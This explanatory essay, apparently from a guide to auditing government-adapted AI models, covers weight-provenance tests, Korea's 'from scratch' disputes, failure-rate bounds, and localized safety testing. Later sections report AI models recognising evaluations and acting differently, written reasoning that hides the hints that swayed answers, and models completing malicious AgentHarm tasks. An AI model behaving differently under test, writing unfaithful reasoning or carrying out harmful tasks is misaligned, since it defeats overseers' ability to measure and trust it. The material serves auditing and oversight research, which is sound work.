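Suppose that two models have nothing to do with each other, and that the gains in each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Because the lists are unrelated, the average of $a_i b_i$ is just $1\times 1=1$. The average of $a_i^2$ is the squared mean plus the variance, $1+0.18^2=1.0324$, and the same holds for $b$. For long lists, then,

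$$\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{1}{1+0.18^2}\approx 0.97$$

These values are illustrative, not measurements from Solar Open or GLM. They show that two unrelated models can score about 97% just because all their gains are near 1.

The simplest fix is to subtract each list's mean before comparing, which turns cosine similarity into Pearson correlation. Unrelated lists then score about zero, give or take $1/\sqrt{n}$ for lists of $n$ numbers. Solar Open's lists have 4,096 entries, so chance would produce scores of about 0.016 in either direction, and a score of 0.3 would need another explanation. The auditor should compare the models layer by layer, because gains that change with depth in both models could create a correlation when all the layers are pooled. She should also run the same comparison on several models that nobody suspects. If they also score 97% against GLM, the original score is not evidence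 that Solar Open and GLM are related.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, made a similar objection the next day. He also pointed out, as Digital Today reported, that the disputed parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model. The specifications in the company's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) support this figure, since two sets of 4,096 gains in each of 48 layers, plus a final set, come to about 397,000 of the model's 102.6 billion parameters. But Kim went too far in adding that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different. Comparing LayerNorm gains can't show whether the rest of the model was copied, which would require comparing the remaining parameters.

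### Better tests of shared weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test whether one model descends from another, with built-in controls. Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of hidden units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units, along with the weights leading in and out of them, doesn't change the output. The seventeenth unit in one model has no special connection to the seventeenth in another if the models started from separate random numbers. But if one model descends from the other, the two units started out identical and usually still resemble each other after fine-tuning.

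The test therefore makes shuffled copies of the first model and measures how often a shuffled copy resembles the second model as closely as the original does. That proportion is a p-value, the probability of such a close match if the models were independent. With 99 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version pairs every unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures whether the pairing restores the original order. Shuffling doesn't change the mean or spread of the weights, so whatever made the LayerNorm figure high would also raise the score of every shuffled copy, and the original would not stand out.

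Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, and the faster version gave them p-values too small for the computer to represent. Comparing Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave unremarkable p-values, from 0.16 to 0.88. The method also correctly linked Llama 2 to a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Domestic adaptation usually involves much less training, so it is unlikely to remove the evidence of a model's ancestry by accident.

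To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. They ran four tests at each of four checkpoints, and one of the sixteen p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units, which defeats the simple test without changing the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore use two sets of weights within each layer that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. They match the two models' units using each set separately, then check whether the two matchings agree. This test also works across different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after they retrained any one of 32 layer blocks from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were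 distributed like true p-values.

Other measures need more care. *FNF* (2026) found that a common one, centered kernel alignment, gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models. It also missed the common origin of Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, an earlier Upstage model that reused Mistral's weights in a changed structure. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) takes the standard deviations of each layer's attention weights, which mix in information from earlier tokens. It then centres and rescales the resulting series and compares it between models. This takes little compute, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that such coarse summaries often fail to tell models apart, and adds a comparison of the main directions in the weight matrices. An auditor could use the summaries to pick out possible base models, then check them with the slower tests.

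When a supplier keeps the weights private, the auditor can examine only the model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a suspect model and its possible base model the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. It then tests whether they agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. The controls should do the same job as the suspect, so those for a French model that writes Python code should be other French or Python models. Output evidence is weaker than weight evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one measure of next-token probabilities, Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to CodeLlama, which was derived from it.

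### What training records add

Upstage answered the accusation mainly with training logs and checkpoints, which Kim presented at a briefing on 2 January to about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers. Ko apologised the next day and said he had gone public before cross-checking his claim.

Kim also used the tokenizer as evidence. About 80,000 of Solar Open's 196,000 vocabulary entries (41%) also appear in GLM's, whereas he said tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70%. The shared entries make up 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000, which is still below his threshold. This supports his claim to have built a separate tokenizer, but it is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can change a model's vocabulary and keep the rest of the model. Raj and colleagues did this openly when they added 32,000 entries to NVIDIA's.

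Training logs give more direct evidence about the weights. A log records the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so if Solar Open started from random weights, with its vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its loss should begin near $\ln(196{,}608)\approx 12.2$. If it started from GLM's weights, the loss would normally begin far lower, unless the developer also replaced the table of token entries.

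The auditor can check the claimed computation too. Upstage planned to train on 20 trillion tokens in three months with 480 of NVIDIA's B200 processors. At six operations per active weight per token, each processor would have to sustain

$$\frac{6\times(1.2\times10^{10})\times(2\times10^{13})}{480\times(7.8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds})}\approx 3.8\times10^{14}$$

operations a second, which is well within the chip's rated speed. If the bills from the data centre showed a tenth of those processor-hours, the story would not hold.

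Someone could falsify a training log, but checkpoints are much harder to fake. The auditor can load each checkpoint, measure its loss and compare the result with the log. She can also resume training briefly from one checkpoint to see whether the model moves towards the next, and compare the earliest checkpoint with the suspected base, since inherited weights would have changed least by then. She needs the checkpoint files themselves for these tests, because viewing them over a livestream is not enough. The tests are more useful if the developer kept more checkpoints.

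### Naver's borrowed encoder

The contest's second dispute concerned Naver Cloud's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which could process images and video as well as text. Its vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, came from Qwen, a model family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders had found that the two encoders' weights were highly similar by both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*. The Pearson result was much better evidence than Ko's, because a shared mean cannot produce a high Pearson correlation. Naver then acknowledged using Qwen's encoder, so both sides agreed on where it came from.

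Naver argued that it had chosen a standard, high-performing module for stability and could substitute its own. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model to the brain. Industry sources put the encoder at about 12% of the model's parameters, some 30,000 times the share in dispute at Upstage. Even if the encoder acts like a nerve, it still matters to an audit. If the hypothetical benefits assistant accepted photographs of payslips, a faulty encoder could misread 1,600 as 1,900 before the language model processed anything.

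When the argument broke out, the ministry had no detailed rule. An official said around 7 January that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. On 15 January the ministry announced that using open source was common, but that an independent model must start from newly initialised weights that its developer then trains. Kan and colleagues report that the government allowed foreign architectures but applied the weights rule even to auxiliary components, and that it decided this only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver passed the benchmark tests but was eliminated for failing the independence requirement. NC AI, another of the five teams, was eliminated for missing the benchmark threshold.

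The definition is clear enough for an auditor to test, and the localised version of Zhu and colleagues' method suits it well because it can link single components of two models that otherwise differ. They used it to find parts that StripedHyena, a hybrid model, shares with Mistral 7B. Critics of the definition include Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, who told Digital Today that what matters is whether the country has the right and ability to modify and run the model independently. A government worried about losing access to a model might reasonably prefer his test, but a government worried about what outsiders put into the weights needs to know who trained them, whatever the licence permits.

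Motif Technologies, a startup, took the vacant place in the contest. On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (2026). By June, Naver had built its own vision encoder, which it presented in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

A model can also inherit only some of its weights from an earlier one. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), about 2.3% of the 250 billion parameters in Upstage's newest entry, or nearly six billion, started from the weights of the first Solar Open. Those weights are Upstage's own, so nothing suggests a breach, but the auditor of the second model now has reason to keep the records of the first.

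### What open training data lets an auditor search

Weight tests cannot detect whether a model learned from text that another model generated. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even when one learned from the other's outputs. Upstage trained the first Solar Open on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. It says that it produced the synthetic text only with open models, and that this text reached 64% of the mixture in later phases. Solar Open can therefore satisfy the ministry's definition and still have learned a good deal from models made elsewhere.

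An auditor needs the training data to see this kind of influence, and open weights don't include it. Drayson chose Nemotron 3 Super as the base for Jupiter-N partly because NVIDIA discloses the model's weights and all of its pretraining and fine-tuning datasets, and he published the nine datasets he added. An auditor can learn from his documentation that Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the answers about British customs and translated the Welsh conversations. Comparing weights would link Jupiter-N to NVIDIA but would not reveal Alibaba's role.

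With the training data, the auditor of the benefits assistant could search for her own test questions, since a model that has seen them may be repeating memorized answers. She could count how often repealed versions of the housing-supplement rules appear alongside the current ones, and check whether the agency's past correspondence still contains claimants' names. She could also look for odd strings that recur next to unusual answers, which might be backdoor triggers, although anyone who planted one would presumably have tried to make it look ordinary. Because the data contains trillions of tokens, she will mostly find problems she already knew to look for.

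The auditor also has to consider whether the published data is what the developer really used. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a partial check. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on, so how well a model remembers each text should correlate with when it was trained on that text. The tests were designed to catch unacknowledged copies of a model, but an auditor could use the same relationship to check a developer's account of its training. A developer who won't publish everything could disclose only the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles. The tests require either a great deal of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models.

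### Known origins and unknown behaviour

Even complete training records are of little help in predicting how a model will behave. The training data for Nemotron 3 Super and Jupiter-N is public, yet both completed most of the tasks in AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks such as fraud and cyberattacks. When Drayson tested Nemotron, it completed 78.6% of them with written reasoning off and 55.4% with it on. Jupiter-N completed slightly fewer, at 73.4% and 53.8%.

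A domestic origin would also not have prevented the benefits assistant from wrongly telling permit holders that they cannot claim. A foreign base model can pass on behaviour of its own, but the assistant could as easily have learned this error from the agency's letters, if officials once refused temporary residents under a law that parliament has since changed. Even if the auditor confirmed the base model, found every licence in order and matched each checkpoint to its log, the error would remain.

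## Testing behaviour and stating what the results bound

A test of the assistant's answers can reveal the permit fault, even though training records may never do so. Before running the test, the auditor has to define a failure. A wrong statement about eligibility clearly counts. She must also decide how to treat a reply in English to a question in the national language, or a reply that only tells the person to phone the agency. If phone referrals pass, an assistant that gave no other answer would get a perfect score.

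She then draws enquiries at random from the service's logs, with names removed, so that each kind of question appears about as often as it does in real use. Before launch there are no logs, so she has to use old letters and call records, whose wording differs from what people type into a chat window. She also writes adversarial inputs meant to make the assistant fail, such as an enquiry that gives two contradictory incomes. These are good for finding faults, but she should report those results separately, because the failure rate on deliberately difficult enquiries is a poor estimate of the rate the public experiences.

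Next, someone has to mark the answers. An official who needs ten minutes to check each answer against the law would take 500 hours to check 3,000, so testers often have another language model mark them and ask people to check a sample of its marks. Finally, the auditor reports the failure rate as an interval. If she finds no failures, the true rate may still be above zero, and she can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

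### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant fails each test independently with probability $p$. The chance that it passes all $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

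Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the assistant gave wrong answers to 0.1% of enquiries, one auditor in twenty who ran 3,000 tests would still see no failures. The result is therefore just enough to support the claim that at least 999 answers in 1,000 are correct. At 200,000 enquiries a month, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 200 wrong answers. To bring the bound down to 20 wrong answers a month, the auditor would need 30,000 tests without a failure.

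A single failure raises the bound to about $4.74/n$, the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing no more than one failure is 5%. For 3,000 tests that is 0.16%, or about 316 wrong answers a month, and the claim of 999 in 1,000 no longer has enough support. The auditor should fix the number of tests in advance so that she can't respond to each failure by adding tests until the bound looks acceptable.

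### How the bound fails

The bound applies to the mix of enquiries that the auditor sampled, and the failure rate in a small group can be much higher. Suppose that 2% of enquiries come from people with temporary residence permits. A random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them, and passing all 60 tests only bounds the failure rate for this group at 5%. A fault that misled one permit holder in fifty would affect 80 people a month, and the audit would have a 30% chance of missing it. The auditor can fix this by drawing extra enquiries from the group and reporting its rate separately. If the sample came from old letters that included hardly any permit holders, she might not notice that the group was underrepresented.

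Many test sets also contain fewer independent tests than their size suggests. A contractor might write 100 enquiries and have a language model reword each one 30 times. If the assistant gets one wording right, it will probably get the others right too. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests such a set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of wordings per enquiry and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two wordings of the same enquiry. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 194 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 1.5%, or about 3,100 wrong answers a month.

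A faulty marker can also produce a clean record. If it catches only a share $c$ of the real failures, the bound becomes $3/(cn)$. A marker that misses a quarter of them raises the assistant's bound from 200 wrong answers a month to 267. The auditor can estimate $c$ with planted errors, just as she tests the supervising officials. The rule of three applies here too, so a marker that catches all 60 of 60 planted errors could still be missing 5% of real ones.

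She needs to make this check in the language of the service. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety tests in English and Korean, compared marks from 24 configurations of language models with human labels. It scored panels of three by F1, which combines the share of harmful content a panel caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect panel scores 1. The panel that did best on the English originals scored 0.882 on them but only 0.754 on Korean versions set in Korea. The most accurate single marker, Claude Opus 4.5, marked only 77.4% of the items and refused the rest. For their main results, Lee and colleagues chose a panel of models from Korean, American and Chinese developers that marked every item and scored at least 0.783 on every version.

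Random sampling is unlikely to catch faults with rare triggers. A fault that appears in one enquiry in 100,000 affects two people a month, and 3,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of including it. That rate may be tolerable for an ordinary mistake, but someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can use it whenever they like, so its frequency in past enquiries does not limit the harm.

### Why the tests need local language and settings

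A government that adapts a foreign model could save time by translating the base developer's tests, but for the benefits assistant this would produce fluent questions about another country's benefits. Correct answers would be weak evidence that the assistant knows the domestic housing supplement or how people in the country describe their permits and wages.

Lee and colleagues, from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, designed an experiment to separate the effect of language from that of setting. They assembled 1,235 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism, fraud and military secrets. Of these, 565 mentioned no particular country, and the models received them in English and in Korean. The other 670 referred to American people, places or institutions. Native Korean speakers prepared each of these in four versions, combining English or Korean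 with an American or Korean setting. To change the setting, they replaced each American reference, such as a military test site, with a Korean counterpart and kept the harmful purpose the same.

Each request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the response. If $y_i$ is 1 when the response contains item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is a severity weight from 1 to 3, the risk score for a response is

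$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A safe refusal scores zero. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and multiplied by 100.

Lee and colleagues had expected Korean settings to get past safety training that centred on Western examples. Across 14 models, however, switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Part of the reason may be that translation made the attacks less effective, since they used tricks such as role-play that the testers had refined in English against American models. The models also refused more of the harmless comparison requests when these were in Korean, in some cases up to about twice as many.

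When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and asked for the harmful content directly, the five closed models complied less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The five general-purpose open models complied more often in Korean, by 6 points. Among the four Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 complied less often in Korean, while K-EXAONE and Upstage's Solar Open showed almost no difference. A government that builds on an open-weight model therefore shouldn't assume that refusals measured in English will hold in its own language, and testing only with translated tricks could mislead it.

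Translating a test without changing its setting can also mislead. From English to Korean, K-EXAONE's risk fell 7.7 points more in American settings than in Korean ones, so a translated American test would have overstated how much the Korean language reduced the risk. Kanana 2 showed a similar gap of 7 points. The other twelve models showed no such effect that survived correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment covers only one pair of languages and countries, so an auditor elsewhere would have to measure this for her own model.

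The auditor of the benefits assistant could borrow the four-way design, but she would need a separate answer key for each setting. A harmful request about one military site is still harmful when it names another, whereas moving a benefits enquiry to another country changes the law that applies and perhaps the correct answer.

### Evaluation awareness

The rule of three also assumes that the assistant responds to tests as it would to real enquiries. Even if the tests perfectly match the mix of real enquiries, this assumption can fail because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Suppose the assistant recognises three quarters of 3,000 tests and never fails on those. Only the other 750 show how it treats the public. If these are as difficult as the rest and it passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.4%,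 or 800 wrong answers a month. If it recognises every test, the results place no bound on its behaviour in real use.

When asked, models can often tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Some of this reflects the style of the transcripts, since about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations came from which model had written the replies. The results also don't show that models consider the question unprompted, or that they act differently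 when they do.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, looked for unprompted awareness of being tested inside Claude Opus 4.6 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and used a trained model to translate the activations at those tokens into text. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 translations referred to a test. Among transcripts of real work with Anthropic's coding tool, 2 of 50 transcripts met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met it. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

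Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work, gives figures for individual sources. The translations indicated awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and on 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding. They indicated it in less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

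These percentages are useful for comparing tests with real use, but not for estimating how many tests the model recognised. Sampling more than 50 tokens would tend to raise the figures, and the translations are sometimes wrong. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it mentioned the possibility of a test in its written output more often than that possibility appeared in the translations. The comparison has better support. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed level on all of them, although some differences were small enough to be noise.

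### Evidence from models that governments can adapt

Researchers have found similar signals in open-weight models of the size governments fine-tune, but the evidence that these signals reflect awareness of testing is weaker. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, some of them close to Amália's size. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts telling the model that it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. In every model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. On 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of awareness of being tested, so an auditor who read only the outputs would have missed most of whatever the probe detected.

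A probe trained to detect tests may detect formatting instead. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then had another model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of test questions written in conversational style. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, misclassified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational tests. This suggests that the model represents something besides format. But the conversational tests all came from one dataset, so the second probe may have learned to recognise that dataset.

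In the largest comparison, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to classify transcripts. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, below the 0.819 that earlier researchers had measured for people. Training to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. On Devbunova's dataset, which separates format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622.

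Nayan and colleagues also tested whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, with mixed results. Across 35 models, telling the model that a grader would assess its response reduced compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, and telling it that the situation was real reduced compliance to 12.2%. In one eight-billion-parameter model, directly shifting the activations towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, and shifting them towards "deployment" made it comply with fewer. A test might therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in use. The choice of marker also affected the results. Of 140 combinations of model and wording, a language-model marker found significant effects in 21, while a marker that searched for keywords found them in one.

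Neither of these multi-model studies included a model that a government had fine-tuned for its own language, and both drew their test prompts mainly from English-language benchmarks. Jupiter-N, with 120 billion parameters, is also much larger than the models they covered. An auditor can reasonably suspect that such a model distinguishes tests from real use, but has no measurement of how much this would change its answers about housing benefits.

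Once the service is running, she can avoid much of the problem by drawing a random sample of the answers the assistant has already given to the public and having officials mark them. The assistant couldn't have singled out those enquiries, because she chose them afterwards. She might find no errors in 3,000 prepared tests and nine in 3,000 live answers. If the true error rates were equal, the probability that all nine errors would fall among the live answers would be 1 in 512. The live enquiries might have been harder, so she should rerun those nine several times in the test environment. If the assistant now consistently gets them right, she has a reason to suspect that it treats tests differently, though she would also have to rule out differences between the test and live software. Live answers can't help her approve the service before launch, and they can't replace paired tests that change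 one fact at a time.

### What an AI Verify report claims

Singapore's AI Verify is a government-backed testing scheme whose reports provide much less than a bound on failures. The country's media and data protection regulators launched it in May 2022 as a pilot for older kinds of AI, and a May 2025 update added the risks of generative AI, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. A company assesses its own system against 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, the foundation lists desired outcomes and the processes that should achieve them, and the company provides documents showing that it carried out those processes. Separate software tools run technical tests.

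The 2022 version had no pass mark. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) described the scheme's purpose as verifying the performance a company claims, through self-assessment or independent assessment. *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, from the media regulator IMDA, warns that the scheme does not guarantee that a tested system will be completely safe or free from bias. That page seems to predate the update, since it describes a toolkit that cannot test language models. The warning would apply equally to the newer version, because its process checks still rely on documents.

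If the benefits agency used AI Verify, a minister could say that it had followed a recognised process and published its test results. He would still need the sample, the marking and the interval to claim that at most one answer in 1,000 is wrong. Local expertise would also matter, since TechNode Global reports that a Singapore pilot of generative AI testing found that risks often depend on the use, culture and language.

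The agency could also hire an outside tester. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the AI Verify Foundation planned to begin accrediting testing firms by the third quarter of 2026. Accreditation would be evidence of the firm's competence, but the agency would still have to specify what it wanted to know. A firm hired to find weaknesses in the assistant will return a list of them, and the agency can't calculate a failure rate from that list.

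## Reading the reasoning the model writes down

Once an auditor has found wrong answers, the agency will want to know why the assistant gave them. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, but experiments suggest that this text often doesn't record why the model reached its answer. The text can still seem like an explanation, because every "no" in the logs comes with a paragraph about incomes and limits. The agency may even want to copy those paragraphs into its letters when people ask for reasons, which would be safe only if they were reliable records of why the model answered as it did.

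### Faithful, plausible and legally adequate

Written reasoning is faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the answer, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and legally adequate if it applies the right rule to the right facts. A text can have any of these qualities without the others. For the man whose hours were cut, "You have a temporary permit, so you cannot claim" would have been faithful but legally inadequate. If he had really earned too much, "Your income is above the limit" would have been legally adequate but unfaithful, because the model would have refused him for his permit anyway.

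An official can check whether the model's written reasoning is legally adequate by comparing it with the case file and the statute. Reading alone can't establish whether that reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its decision, because a reader can't tell from the text whether it omits a factor that influenced the model.

Researchers who work on overseeing AI systems often settle for a weaker property called monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, treats it as the ability of a monitor, either a person or another model, to predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility, a still weaker property, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. It doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, so a clear paragraph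 about the wrong income would pass.

The auditor should also check whether the model writes its reasons before or after its decision. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), researchers had models choose between people requesting resources from richer and poorer regions, and the output format put the decision before the analysis. An analysis written after the decision can't have influenced it, so the researchers reported these texts as stated reasons, not as explanations of the models' behaviour. If the contractor's software asks the benefits assistant for a decision and then a justification, the auditor should treat every justification in the agency's files the same way.

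### Hint experiments

In the standard test of faithfulness, a researcher asks a model a question twice, first on its own and then with an irrelevant hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. In April 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

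Young extended the test to twelve models that he describes as open-weight. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. (Young lists the size of Seed-1.6-Flash as undisclosed, which would be odd for an open-weight model. The next lowest, QwQ-32B, scored 56.3%.) A small model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which also supplied the bases for Jupiter-N and Gnani-Evon, scored 60.9%.

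How often models acknowledged a hint depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it attributed a wrong answer to the model itself in an earlier conversation. People make similar statements when they write to benefits offices ("you told me last week that I can't claim"), so the auditor should include such messages in her own tests.

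These rates depend heavily on who marks the reasoning. Young got his main figures by asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any text containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. The hints also affect the rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main results, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, a difference he attributes partly to his more explicit hints. A supplier's claim that a model is "90% faithful" therefore tells an agency very little unless it knows which hints were used and who marked the reasoning.

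An omitted hint doesn't always prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer users see. By a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. An agency that saves only the assistant's answers would therefore lose most of the acknowledgments an auditor could have found.

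### When the model needs its reasoning

Most hint experiments use questions that the model could answer without writing anything first, so the text may be a justification for an answer it had already computed. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing, it has to write down its real reasoning.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this argument on four open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's laboratory values and other details. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. They then deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and sampled the model's answer at least a thousand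 times with and without that detail.

If the model gives a certain answer at rate $p_1$ with the detail and $p_0$ without it, then the share of those answers that the detail must have influenced is at least

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct diagnoses, and a field recording a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a factor in its written reasoning. Sex may well be relevant to a diagnosis, so the problem is the missing explanation.

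Bürger and colleagues then looked for the point at which the model had settled on its answer. Inserting the patient's sex there, while leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged, produced only about 7% of the full effect. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning, which changed because of the patient's sex but didn't mention it. A reader who saw only one version would have had no reason to suspect that the patient's sex had affected the answer.

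The formula also works for the benefits assistant. Suppose an auditor runs one permit holder's enquiry a thousand times with the permit mentioned and a thousand times without, and the assistant answers "no" 900 times with it and 600 times without. Then $R=(0.9-0.6)/0.9$, so the permit influenced at least a third of the 900 refusals. If the written reasoning cites the permit in only 45 of those 900, it leaves the permit out of most of the refusals that the permit influenced. But Bürger and colleagues stress that such an experiment can't show which individual responses the detail influenced. If the permit holder asks why he was refused, the auditor can tell him only how likely it is that the permit influenced the answer.

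### Reasoning in the national language

Young's questions and hints were in English, so his rates may not hold for a model that reasons in Welsh or Portuguese. The model may not reason in the national language at all. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study of Japanese, notes that reasoning models tend to fall back on English or Chinese in their intermediate steps. An official who reads only the national language would then have to rely on a translation of the log.

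Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, told models to think in a chosen language and found that compliance and accuracy varied between languages. They also cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that half. Models relied on their reasoning more in some languages than in others. An agency that tells its assistant to reason in the national language should therefore repeat its accuracy and faithfulness tests afterwards, since the instruction may change the answers as well as the written reasoning.

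### A paired test for the benefits assistant

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) turned the hint experiment into a method for auditing decisions. They gave seven models loan, hiring and university admission files in pairs that differed in one attribute. They reported an unmentioned bias if the decision changed significantly more often in one direction than the other and the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one file and acceptable in the other.

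An auditor could adapt the method to test whether nationality affects the assistant's advice:

1. Draw 1,000 enquiries for which the law makes nationality irrelevant, and write two versions of each that differ only in the nationality stated. Keep the names and spelling the same.
2. Run both versions through the service as the public uses it, and save the written reasoning along with the answers.
3. Run one version a second time, to see how often the advice changes when the enquiry doesn't.
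4. Count the changed pairs in each direction.
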